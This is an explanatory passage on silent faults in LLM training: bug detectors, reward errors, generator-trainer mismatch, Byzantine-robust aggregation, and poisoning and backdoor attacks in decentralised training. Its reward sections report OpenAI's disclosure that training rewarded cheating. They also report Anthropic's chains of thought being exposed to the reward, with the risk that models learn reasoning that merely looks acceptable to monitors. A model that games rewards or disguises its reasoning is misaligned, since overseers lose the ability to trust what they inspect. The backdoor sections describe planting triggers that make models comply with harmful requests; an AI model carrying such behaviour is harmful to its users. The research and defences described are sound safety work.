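### Learning the rules of a correct run

If these bugs don't show up in the loss, a check has to look at what the program does. Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck to do this. It infers rules from short runs of example programs with no known bugs, then tests whether another training run follows them.

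TrainCheck first records the example runs, logging calls to library functions and every change to the model and the optimizer. The full arrays of numbers would take up too much space, so it stores hashes instead, which are short codes much like the fingerprints in AEGIS.

Next, it fills in five templates with what it finds in the log. A template may require two variables to have equal values, one function to run before another, or one event to contain another. For example, each call to the optimizer should include a change to the parameters.

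Most of the resulting candidates hold only some of the time, so TrainCheck looks for a condition that separates the cases where a candidate holds from those where it fails. If it finds no such condition, it discards the candidate.

The BLOOM bug shows why the condition matters. The candidate rule was that a parameter has the same value on different GPUs. In the example run, this failed 38 times for every time it held, because most parameters were slices, which should differ. A filter that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded it. TrainCheck found that the rule holds across tensor-parallel GPUs whenever the software has marked a parameter as not split. Two GPUs were enough to find this condition. When the researchers reproduced the bug, clipping first took effect in the second step, and TrainCheck raised an alarm in the third.

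Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one step of the bug taking effect. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient norm for spikes, stalls or outliers caught two, both in models that had stopped learning entirely. Six of the 20 errors came from the survey that had guided TrainCheck's design, which may slightly inflate TrainCheck's result. TrainCheck also helped find six previously undiagnosed bugs.

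The two errors it missed involved things it does not record. One was a wrong count of the total training steps, which made training end early. The other corrupted a saved checkpoint without affecting the training itself.

The false alarm rate stayed below 2% when the rules came from five or six similar programs. Rules from poorly matched examples were less reliable. In one investigation, rules from a single, quite different program produced 100 alarms, of which 52 pointed to the real bug, an optimizer that held the wrong parameters and so never updated the model. Another 26 flagged the absence of a function that this model does not use, which an engineer would have to check but could dismiss quickly.

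TrainCheck's checks slowed training by less than 2% for most realistic programs. They interfere with PyTorch's compiler and do not cover code written in languages faster than Python, which runs some of the heaviest calculations. TrainCheck also cannot judge whether a gradient is too large, because it compares hashes, which show only whether two numbers differ, not by how much.

### Comparing with an independent calculation

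Rules learned from a framework's own examples can miss a mistake that the examples share. This matters most for a new model, whose code few people have run. Wen and colleagues therefore check the framework against an independent source, such as the model's official files or a separate calculation of the same step.

For the gradient, they take the first layers of the released model and train them for one step in the framework. They compute the same step on an ordinary processor with the code the model's developers published, in 32-bit precision. For each component, such as attention, the relative error is

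$$s = \frac{\lVert g - g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert},$$

where $g$ is the framework's gradient and $g_{\text{ref}}$ the independent one. The component fails if $s$ is more than four times the noise, meaning the error that comes from rounding or from repeating the same run. In tests on three models, components without a known defect reached up to 3.44 times the noise, and steps with a known defect that failed the check were at least 4.35 times above it. The limit of four separates the two, but without much room.

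This comparison uncovered a mistake in the training of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight GPUs. The software summed one set of gradients across the GPUs twice, so the parameters received eight times the correct gradient.

When training resumes from a checkpoint, each worker's state should match the saved state bit for bit. Wen and colleagues found five silent mismatches. In one, the optimizer's step count was lost. If the count returns to one but the running averages keep their accumulated values, AdamW applies a correction meant for averages that have just started from zero. The first update is then about 2.2 times the right size with the K2 Team's settings, and a third of the right size with the standard settings. The resumed run's loss differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%, while repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%.

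Comparisons like these were the first to find 29 of the 32 silent problems. Reading the code found two, and watching whole runs found one, though whole runs were better at exposing crashes and hangs. Comparison requires an independent version, which one of the five models lacked for its layers. If a framework runs the developers' own code, any bug in that code appears in both versions.

### How a reward steers an update

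A mistaken reward can make an update wrong even when all of the software is correct. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods of reinforcement learning, the gradient for an answer $y$ that the model gives to a task $x$ is

$$g = -A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives the answer, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ measures how the logarithm of that probability changes with each parameter. The advantage $A$ is the verifier's score relative to an average. The update makes the answer more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the gradient grows with the magnitude of $A$. The reward enters only through $A$, so a wrong reward can reverse the gradient or change its size without affecting the rest of the calculation.

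GRPO, a common method for training models on mathematics, has the model answer the same task several times. It calculates $A$ for each answer as the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0, the correct answers get $A = 1.73$ and the wrong ones get $A = -0.58$. If the verifier then accepts one of the wrong answers by mistake, that answer also earns a reward of 1.

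| | Correct verifier | One mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| $A$ for the two correct answers | 1.73 | 1.29 |
| $A$ for the answer accepted by mistake | −0.58 | 1.29 |
| $A$ for the other five answers | −0.58 | −0.77 |

The update now reinforces a wrong answer as strongly as the two right ones, and it reinforces the right ones less than before. None of the values is unusual, and the average reward, which the team watches for signs of progress, has gone up. If the verifier makes the same mistake every time, the model learns to produce more wrong answers of that kind, and the average reward keeps rising.

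### Rewards that developers got wrong

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of a mistaken reward. ChatGPT offered several personalities, including one called Nerdy, for which a reward in training encouraged a playful style. The reward unintentionally favoured metaphors with goblins and other creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than other answers to the same task.

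The habit first became clear in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained about an overfamiliar tone, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, which did not seem alarming at the time. The cause emerged only after GPT-5.4, when a second analysis showed that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs with and without the words, and found that one reward stood out.

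The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins and gremlins grew by nearly the same proportion when that personality wasn't in use. The model uses the same parameters in every setting, so an update that makes a phrase more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others. OpenAI also reused answers from reinforcement learning as examples for later fine-tuning. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

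Because of this reuse, switching off the reward was not enough, so OpenAI also filtered the training data. It retired the personality in March 2026, about four months after it first noticed the habit. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to that model's Codex prompt to suppress mentions of the creatures. The instruction changes what the model writes but not its parameters.

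Goblins are harmless. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed a more serious problem, that its training had rewarded cheating.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers who want to monitor a model by reading this text try to keep it out of the reward calculation, since a model rewarded for acceptable-looking reasoning may learn to write it regardless of what it goes on to do. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* relays Anthropic's report that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for so long that it also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

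A similar error had already affected Opus 4.6, in far fewer episodes near the end of training. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after noticing the earlier error. The 8% does not measure how much the models changed, since a reward function can receive a text without using it to calculate the score. But a team cannot easily determine the effect from the finished model, because if the model has learned to make its reasoning look acceptable, that reasoning will also look normal to the people who check it.

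### When the generator and the trainer disagree

Reinforcement learning usually involves two programs. A fast one, such as vLLM, generates the answers, and a training program, such as PyTorch's FSDP, then computes the gradient. Both use the same parameters, but they do the arithmetic differently, including the order in which they add numbers, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

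*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from a competition math problem. The generator wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers". Where the generator wrote "that", the trainer's most likely continuation was a colon and a line break. The two differed far less on most tokens, but the paper found a few extreme cases in each batch, where their log probabilities differed by up to about 1.0, or a factor of 2.7 in probability.

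Each program on its own makes only ordinary rounding errors, which do not count as corruption. The update is wrong because its formula assumes that the answers came from the model as the trainer computes it, but they came from a slightly different one. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that a 2025 report by Yao and colleagues had already shown that vLLM and FSDP produce different results with identical parameters. It was harder to establish how much harm this mismatch does, because a collapse in reinforcement learning can have many other causes.

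*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* isolates the effect with VeXact, a generator that reproduces the trainer's probabilities bit for bit. The researchers used REINFORCE to train a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics twice, once with vLLM as the generator and once with VeXact. With vLLM, the model improved until about step 280, then its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its score on competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the model kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and a competition score of 0.534.

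In these runs the gradient norm and the loss also became unstable, so an engineer would at least have seen that something was wrong. There was less warning when a smaller model was trained with GRPO, which makes several updates from each batch of answers and limits how far a token's probability may move from its old value. That old value can come from either the generator or the trainer. When it came from the generator, the reward fell to about 0.4 without a comparable spike in the loss. When it came from the trainer, the reward fell from 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to nearly zero after step 1,665. During the early decline, a standard estimate of how far each update moved the model stayed close to its level in the healthy run, where the reward stayed at about 0.93.

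Another test suggests why the generator's value did not save the run. The researchers checked whether updates raised the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowered it for tokens with a negative one. In the first ten steps, the probability moved the wrong way for 17.3% of tokens with vLLM and for none with VeXact. The trainer improves its own version of the model, but part of that improvement is lost when the generator runs the same parameters.

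The usual correction gives each token an importance weight,

$$w = \min\!\left(\frac{p}{q},\ \tau\right),$$

where $p$ is the trainer's probability for the token, $q$ is the generator's, and $\tau$ is an upper limit. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The generator gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the trainer 0.3 and 0.7. The weights are then $0.3/0.2 = 1.5$ and $0.7/0.8 = 0.875$. The first token appears in 20% of answers but counts one and a half times, which gives it the 30% influence it would have had if the trainer had written the answers. The limit $\tau$ prevents a rare token with a huge ratio from dominating the update, at the price of leaving part of its error uncorrected. Yao and colleagues introduced this method, truncated importance sampling, in the same 2025 report.

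The weight corrects the choice of each token given the text before it. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it does not correct for how likely that earlier text was. In a long answer, these small differences add up. In the experiments with VeXact, the best results came from combining the weights with a rule that discards whole answers whose accumulated mismatch is too large. This combination followed the healthy run closely, but the rule also discards answers the model could have learned from. Without a reference such as VeXact, the limits have to be set largely by trial and error.

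No single correction suits every cause. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch* cites experiments with score centering, which subtracts the mismatch's average effect on the gradient. It worked best on its own when the generator used coarsely rounded numbers. When the generator received new parameters only every 64 steps, score centering alone fell behind and needed importance weights as well.

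Making the two programs' arithmetic match removes the mismatch at its source and avoids these choices, but it is slower. Training in float16 instead narrows the gap between the programs, because this 16-bit format has eleven significant binary digits while bfloat16 has eight. The evidence for VeXact comes from mathematics tasks and models of up to 30 billion parameters, so it does not show how often mismatch alone would make a much larger run fail.

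## Can someone corrupt the updates on purpose?

Yes, and what an attacker can do depends on what they can reach. Some projects train a model on computers that strangers contribute over the internet. These strangers can send any updates they like, but only from their own machines. An employee or intern at a company may be able to change the training code, the rewards or the checkpoints, and so affect every worker at once. Someone with no access to the project can still publish text online and hope that the developers collect it. If they do, the workers will compute gradients from that text.

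Unlike a faulty chip, an attacker can choose the error that does the most harm or is hardest to notice. Most of the research concerns attacks by participants in the training, because a network open to strangers can't avoid that risk.

### One bad worker against an average

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a plain average cannot tolerate even one Byzantine worker. The proof covers any weighted sum of the workers' gradients in which no weight is zero. If a Byzantine worker knows the other gradients $g_1,\dots,g_{n-1}$ and wants the average to equal some vector $U$, it can send

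$$g_n = nU - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} g_i .$$

The other gradients then cancel out, leaving only $U$. For example, if four honest workers report 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4 for one parameter, their average is 1.075. A fifth worker can change the average to −1.0 by reporting −9.3.

A median does not depend on how far away the extreme values are. The middle one of the five numbers is 1.0, and it stays 1.0 even if the fifth worker reports minus one million. When there are many parameters, the server takes a separate median for each one.

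Blanchard and colleagues proposed a different rule, Krum, which picks one worker's entire gradient and discards the rest. The engineer decides how many Byzantine workers, $f$, the rule should withstand. Krum gives each gradient a score, the sum of the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, and keeps the gradient with the lowest score. With $n=5$ workers and $f=1$, each score uses the two nearest neighbours.

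| Reported gradient | Squared distances to the two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1.4 | 0.09 + 0.16 | 0.25 |
| −9.3 | 102.01 + 106.09 | 208.10 |

Krum also picks 1.0. It scores each value by its distances to only its nearest neighbours, because attackers can work together. If the score included all distances, some attackers could report distant values to pull the group's centre away, and another could report that centre and be picked.

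Krum's guarantee requires more than $2f+2$ workers. It also requires the honest gradients to be accurate, with a spread that is small compared with the gradient itself. Later attacks exploited that spread.

### Staying inside the normal spread

Honest workers report different gradients because each one processes different data. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that an attacker can keep false values within this normal variation. If the fifth worker in the example had reported 0.88 instead of −9.3, its Krum score would have been about 0.021, the lowest of the five. Krum would have selected that value, which is 18% below the honest average. One such step has little effect, but the attacker can push in the same direction at every step and in every parameter.

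If all workers draw their data from the same source, the attacker can estimate the normal spread of gradients from the machines it controls, without seeing the honest workers' gradients. Baruch and colleagues calculated that an attacker with 24 of 50 workers could shift the values by up to 1.75 standard deviations and still expect to control the median.

They tested the attack on a small image classifier that reached 59.6% accuracy without interference. A fifth of the workers were corrupt and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. Under Krum, accuracy fell by 66%, to about 20%. It fell by 45% with a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values before averaging, and by 52% with Bulyan, which combines the two methods. With the plain average, it fell by only 28% because the honest workers diluted the shift. Plain averaging is still a poor defence, since a cruder attack defeats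 it completely.

Baruch and colleagues also planted backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. A model trained on handwritten digits learned to misread nearly every image with a small pattern in one corner, whichever of the three protective rules was used. Its accuracy on ordinary digits fell by about one percentage point, so a team watching only accuracy would have had little reason to investigate.

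### Using each worker's history

A small deliberate shift looks like noise in any one step, but over many steps it adds up while ordinary noise averages out. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that any rule that judges each step on its own, including the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan, can be left with an error that persists however long training lasts. The paper also presents a defence that uses this difference between shifts and noise.

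Their defence has each worker send a running average of its gradients,

$$m_{i,t} = (1-\beta)\,g_{i,t} + \beta\, m_{i,t-1},$$

where $g_{i,t}$ is worker $i$'s gradient at step $t$. AdamW keeps a similar average, but only of the combined gradient, in which the individual workers are no longer visible. With $\beta = 0.9$, the average covers roughly the last ten gradients. By the paper's estimate, the honest workers' standard deviation then falls to about a third of its former value. A constant shift of one old standard deviation keeps its size, so it now lies about three standard deviations from the honest average.

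The server combines these averages with a rule called centred clipping. It starts from the previous step's result $v$ and limits how far each worker can pull away from it:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert m_i - v\rVert}\right).$$

Suppose the workers send the five numbers from the example, with $v = 1.0$ and a limit $\tau = 0.5$. The honest workers' deviations are −0.2, 0, 0.1 and 0.4, and the rule cuts the fifth worker's from −10.3 to −0.5, so the result is 0.96. Whatever the fifth worker reports, it cannot move the result by more than $\tau/n$, or 0.1. Ordinary gradient clipping doesn't limit one worker's influence in this way, because it acts after the bad value has entered the average.

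Karimireddy and colleagues trained an image classifier with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine in most tests. Centred clipping did best in almost all the tests, and with running averages it performed nearly as well as training without an attacker, even under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results because it covers at most 10% Byzantine workers and its error bound contains a factor of 4,000, which the researchers did not try to reduce.

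The defence also assumes that the same workers are bad throughout. If attackers could change identity at every step, no method could guarantee success. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants, which is easy in a company's data centre and harder in a network that anyone can join.

### Why large runs rarely use these rules

A correct gradient can be an outlier. In another test, with no attackers, Karimireddy and colleagues made the data uneven, with half of the images in one class, a quarter in the next, and so on. Krum and the median rules reached only 75% accuracy, the combined share of the two most common classes, because they kept discarding the gradients for the other eight. The researchers warn of the same effect in language tasks, where rare cases matter.

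The problem is worse when each worker sees less data. If 1,000 workers shared one of the K2 Team's batches, each would get about four sequences, and a single sequence in a rare language could make a worker's gradient look suspicious. As a result, the model might never learn that language properly.

These differences change from step to step, so a running average reduces them. Averaging cannot help when each participant always trains on different data, as in federated learning, where hospitals or phone users keep their data private and share only updates. Honest participants' updates then differ consistently, much as an attacker's would. Karimireddy and colleagues called this case an open challenge.

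Comparing gradients also takes a lot of memory and computation. One gradient for the K2 Team's largest model is as large as the model itself, about 1.5 terabytes. With 1,000 workers, all-reduce adds the gradients up as they travel, so it never has to store them all at once. Krum needs every individual gradient, a total of 1.5 petabytes at each step, and compares about 500,000 pairs. A median needs only one pass over the numbers, but it still needs every worker's separate value for each parameter. The work for centred clipping grows only in proportion to the number of workers.

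Comparing smaller updates takes less computation. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original matrices unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to each. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, thin matrices of width 8 contain 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The server uses a neural network and past checkpoints to look for participants whose updates don't fit with the others. The method improved accuracy by 1.21% over existing defences on two topic-classification datasets. That is a small gain on an easy task, and LoRA does not replace the full gradients of pretraining.

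### Poisoned answers in shared reinforcement learning

Participants in reinforcement learning can avoid sending gradients. In decentralised GRPO, each participant generates answers to tasks and shares the text. Everyone then scores all the answers and updates their own copy of the model. Text is far smaller than a gradient, so the method suits home internet connections, but sharing it also gives an attacker another way to corrupt the updates.

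In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) trained four copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with an attacker controlling one copy and supplying a quarter of the answers. They repeated each experiment five times. The malicious answers solved the task but also contained something unwanted. A typical reward checks only the format and the final result, so these answers earned full marks. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in an answer, so the honest models learned the unwanted part along with the solution.

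The effects differed by type:

- **An irrelevant phrase.** Nearly all of the honest models' answers contained it within about 40 rounds of training.
- **A false sum.** The honest models learned that 2 and 2 make 5, with a success rate of around 90%.
- **An unsafe import.** More than half of the honest models' programs loaded a code library that an attacker could control.
- **Excessive length.** The honest models' answers became more than twice as long, which would make the model more expensive to run.

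The attack needs a larger share of the participants if everyone answers the same tasks, because honest answers compete with malicious ones in each group. When participants choose their own tasks, an attacker supplies every answer in its group. In that setting, the false sum spread almost as well when the attacker contributed a smaller share.

Blagoev and colleagues tried two defences. The first requires each token to be among the shared model's 50 most likely choices, to check that the model could plausibly have written it. This stopped the phrase and the unsafe import, but not the false sum, because "5" is a plausible enough token after a sum. The second uses a separate 14-billion-parameter model to screen each answer and reject malicious ones. It also stopped the phrase and the import. The false sum spread at first, but the honest models unlearned it after about 50 rounds. Neither defence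 stopped the long answers, which were correct and came from the trained model itself.

The judge accepted only 75% of a set of good human-written solutions, along with 1.5% of answers with the false sum and 3.8% of those with the phrase. A larger judge with 32 billion parameters accepted 96% of the good solutions, but also 37% of the answers with the phrase. The researchers suspect that the larger judge focused on the mathematics and ignored the irrelevant text.

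Exact replay would be a stronger check. If every participant runs the same model with deterministic software and publishes its random seed, anyone can regenerate an answer and compare it with the original. Blagoev and colleagues did not build this, and it would not work in networks whose participants train different models or whose machines round differently.

### Backdoors from one slice of a model

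A large model does not fit on a home computer, so some networks use pipeline parallelism, in which each participant holds a few consecutive layers. Each participant processes the intermediate results from the previous layers and passes its own results on. During the backward pass, gradients travel the other way.

Taking an average or median across workers does not protect this exchange. As Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) explain in *SENTINEL*, the next participant uses the intermediate results directly, so wrong numbers spread before there is anything to average. The errors may also grow as they spread and look abnormal only several layers later, making an honest participant appear responsible.

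Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* that an attacker who controls one slice of a model can plant a backdoor. They split a one-billion-parameter Llama model into four slices and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. The attacker controlled only the second slice and never saw the model's input or output text. It prepared a harmful change to its own layers in advance and introduced it gradually during training.

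The finished model complied with 94% of harmful requests that included the trigger, compared with 20% for a model fine-tuned without an attacker. The loss on held-out finance conversations hardly changed, so it gave no useful warning. Further safety training reduced the success rate, but the backdoor still worked for more than 60% of harmful requests. The same safety training removed the backdoor when the attacker had made the whole change at the start.

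The test used one small model and one dataset. The attacker also knew the original model and which layers it would receive, though this is easy to find out in an open network. Ersoy and colleagues have not yet tested any defence.

Dolatabadi and colleagues' system places trusted computers between the slices. These computers keep running averages of the numbers that pass through and compare each new message with those averages, using measures such as distance and the number of flipped signs. The system bans a participant immediately for a deviation 100 times the limit, or after five smaller violations. One hundred clean steps cancel a violation. With these checks, the network doesn't have to do all the work twice, which would halve its capacity.

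The system trained models of up to four billion parameters with up to 176 workers. Across more than 75 attack set-ups, it caught the attacks that raised the loss most and sometimes missed weaker ones. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that the weak attacks do little harm to training. That holds if the attacker wants to ruin the model, but the backdoor in the Llama model did its damage with almost no change in the loss. The system's averages also adapt to gradual change, which a patient attacker might exploit. The system needs a starting period with only honest workers, and trusted operators for the first and last layers.

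### What open networks check

Pluralis Research, the company behind that system, also ran one of the largest public tests of training with strangers' computers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how 330 contributed machines helped train an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

The network's main defense was to limit what contributors could control. A gatekeeper verified the software package of each machine trying to join. Contributors could hold only middle layers, while the company ran the first and last ones. Every 20 steps, machines with the same layers averaged part of their parameters, and only the company's machines calculated the average. A new machine with out-of-date parameters had no weight in the average for its first 500 steps. Machines also shut down if they detected invalid values in their gradients.

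Most of these measures work better against accidents than sabotage. For example, the delay is meant to keep outdated parameters out of the average, but an attacker could wait until it ends. The combined value is still a weighted average, so Blanchard and colleagues' result applies to any attacker who gets past the software check.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a network that instead judged the contributions themselves. Earlier projects had mostly relied on approved participants, but this one let anyone help train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant trained separately for a while, then sent a heavily compressed version of its parameter changes.

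A validator scored each participant's contribution by how much it lowered the loss, both on the data assigned to that participant and on other data. A contribution should help more on the assigned data, so if it doesn't, the participant may have skipped the work or copied someone else's. The network also scaled contributions to the median size so that nobody could gain influence by sending a huge one.

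*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) introduced the scoring scheme and used it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds. Each round used only the 15 best-scoring contributions. In simulations, participants who trained on more data scored higher, and those whose model had drifted from the shared one scored lower. The comparison only works well if everyone starts each round from the same parameters, so it would be harder to use in a network whose copies of the model drift apart between averaging steps.

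Scoring by loss rewards useful work and catches crude sabotage. It is much less suited to detecting backdoors, because the validator would have to test text that contains the trigger, and only the attacker knows the trigger.

### An insider at ByteDance

Rules that compare workers do not help against an insider who changes the program every worker runs. The median is then as wrong as the average, and no worker stands out.

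The best-known case is from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024, ByteDance said publicly that an intern on its commercial technology team had maliciously interfered with model training in a research project. It had dismissed the intern in August and informed the intern's university and industry bodies. The company said the interference did not affect its commercial products or its main large language models.

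Posts on Chinese social media had put the damage at more than 8,000 GPUs and tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated. Anonymous accounts also alleged that the intern had altered shared code for weeks and attended the meetings where colleagues tried to find the fault. ByteDance's statement did not confirm these details.

In November 2024, Reuters and other news organisations reported that ByteDance was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan, about 1.1 million dollars, and that a district court in Beijing had agreed to hear the case. Agreeing to hear a case does not mean the court has found the claims to be true.

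The confirmed facts are that ByteDance accused an intern of deliberate interference, dismissed him and sued. The company did not explain how the interference worked. The interference may have put wrong updates into models, or only made jobs crash or run badly. The case is good evidence that insider sabotage is a practical concern, but it provides little evidence of how well a hidden change to the gradients would work.

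### Planted text

Developers collect much of their training text from the internet, where anyone can publish. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the number of documents an attacker controls matters more than the percentage of the training text. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage, which would become harder as datasets grew.

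In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training data. Each planted document linked a trigger phrase to random tokens, so a successful backdoor would make the model produce gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

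The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not reliably with 100. The largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. A plausible explanation is that the trigger phrase rarely occurs in ordinary text, so training on more clean text does little to change the model's response to it.

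Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and the researchers chose it partly because it is easy to measure during training. The experiments don't show whether so few documents could teach a model something more complex, such as writing insecure code, or whether the number stays the same for much larger models. The K2 Team's first training stage used about 58 times as much text as the largest run in the study. An attacker must also get the documents past any filters the developers use and into the dataset.

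Once the planted documents are in the training data, each worker correctly computes the gradient for its text, so checksums and replays detect no error, just as with a mistaken reward. The update is still poisoned, because the developers never meant to train on those documents.

The gradient is unlikely to look strange either. An average planted document has about 1,700 tokens, while one of the K2 Team's batches has 33.6 million. If 250 such documents were spread over the team's 450,000 steps, at least 449,750 steps would contain none of them, and a single document would make up about one in 20,000 of the tokens in its batch.

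## What does one bad update do to a model after it is applied?

A bad update changes the model's parameters once, but its gradient also enters the optimizer's running averages and keeps affecting later updates after the fault is gone. The arithmetic for a single parameter shows how large each effect is.

### One bad gradient in AdamW

Suppose a parameter's gradient has been 0.01 for long enough that AdamW's averages have settled at $m = 0.01$ and $v = 0.0001$. Then $m/\sqrt v = 1$, and every update moves the parameter by the learning rate, a distance referred to below as one normal step. Weight decay and the constant $\epsilon$ are left out because they hardly matter here.

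Now the gradient is 10 for one step and then 0.01 again, without clipping. With decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, the averages become

$$m = 0.9\times 0.01 + 0.1\times 10 = 1.009,$$
$$v = 0.999\times 0.0001 + 0.001\times 10^2 = 0.1001,$$

and the update is $1.009/\sqrt{0.1001} = 3.2$ normal steps. The gradient was a thousand times too large, but the update is only about three times too large because the bad value inflates both averages.

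The parameter keeps moving afterwards. After $k$ more steps, the averages are

$$m_k = 0.01 + 0.999\times 0.9^k, \qquad v_k \approx 0.0001 + 0.1\times 0.999^k .$$

The excess in $m$ shrinks by a tenth at every step, while $v$ barely changes over the same period. The movement that the bad gradient causes is therefore close to a geometric series:

$$\sum_{k\ge 0}\frac{0.999\times 0.9^k}{\sqrt{0.1\times 0.999^k}} \approx 3.16\sum_{k\ge 0} 0.9005^k = \frac{3.16}{0.0995} \approx 32 .$$

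The parameter moves about as far as it would in 32 normal steps, and 99% of that movement happens within 44 steps. A bad gradient of −10 would have moved it about as far in the wrong direction.

After the jump, the parameter almost stops. Its gradient is back at 0.01, but $\sqrt v$ is still around 0.3 instead of 0.01. Compared with a normal step, the correct gradient now produces an update of length

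$$\frac{0.01}{\sqrt{v_k}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 1000\times 0.999^k}} .$$

Each step is 3% of its normal size at first. It reaches 50% after about 5,800 steps and 71% after about 6,900, when $1000\times 0.999^k$ has fallen to 1. The lost movement adds up to about 5,600 normal steps, far more than the jump, which equaled 32. The example exaggerates the loss because real gradients fluctuate and often change sign, so few parameters would have moved steadily in one direction for thousands of steps.

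Large runs often use 0.95 as the second decay rate, as the K2 Team did. The same calculation then gives much smaller figures.

| | Second rate 0.999 | Second rate 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt v$ just after the bad gradient | 0.32 | 2.24 |
| Length of the bad update, in normal steps | 3.2 | 0.45 |
| Total movement from the bad gradient, in normal steps | 32 | 6 |
| Steps until updates are back to 71% of normal | 6,900 | 210 |
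| Movement missed, in normal steps | 5,600 | 180 |

At $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the new gradient has a weight of 5% in $v$, compared with 0.1% at $\beta_2 = 0.999$. The larger weight damps the jump more strongly, and the bad value decays in $v$ about 50 times faster.

A larger error would not make the parameter jump further. For any huge gradient, the bad update approaches $0.1/\sqrt{0.001} = 3.16$ normal steps, because the gradient's size cancels out. A larger error does lengthen the stall, and each tenfold increase adds about 4,600 steps at $\beta_2 = 0.999$, or 90 steps at $\beta_2 = 0.95$. An error of ordinary size does very little. If the gradient is −0.01 for one step, $v$ does not change, and the parameter ends up two normal steps behind.

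Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SPAM*, simulated a similar spike by placing a single value of 10 among noisy gradients that averaged 0.1. The average $m$ recovered in about 50 steps, but $v$ was still inflated after 200. In real training runs, they found gradient entries up to 1,000 times their typical size, usually together with small bumps in the loss. When they set the spiked entries to zero while training a 60-million-parameter model, the finished model predicted text better. Nobody had injected these spikes, so a gradient can do this kind of harm even if every chip computed it correctly.

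### What clipping changes

Suppose the rest of the gradient has a norm of 0.5 and the clipping threshold is 1.0. The bad entry raises the norm to about 10, so clipping divides the whole gradient by 10 and AdamW receives the bad entry as 1.0. With a second decay rate of 0.999, the parameter still moves the distance of about 30 normal steps, compared with 32 without clipping. The stall falls from 6,900 steps to 2,300. AdamW already limits the jump, so clipping helps mainly by keeping the square of the unclipped entry out of $v$.

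Every other parameter receives a tenth of its correct gradient for one step, so it loses only about nine tenths of a normal step in total.

A clipping threshold on the whole gradient can miss an error confined to a few entries. *AdaGC* (2025) therefore gives each tensor (an array of parameters) its own threshold, based on a running average of that tensor's recent gradient norms. This also avoids clipping the rest of the model unnecessarily. In one run described in *Reactive Optimizers* (2026), 17 of the 18 logged gradient spikes came from a single component, and under a global threshold, each spike also shrank the updates to every other tensor.

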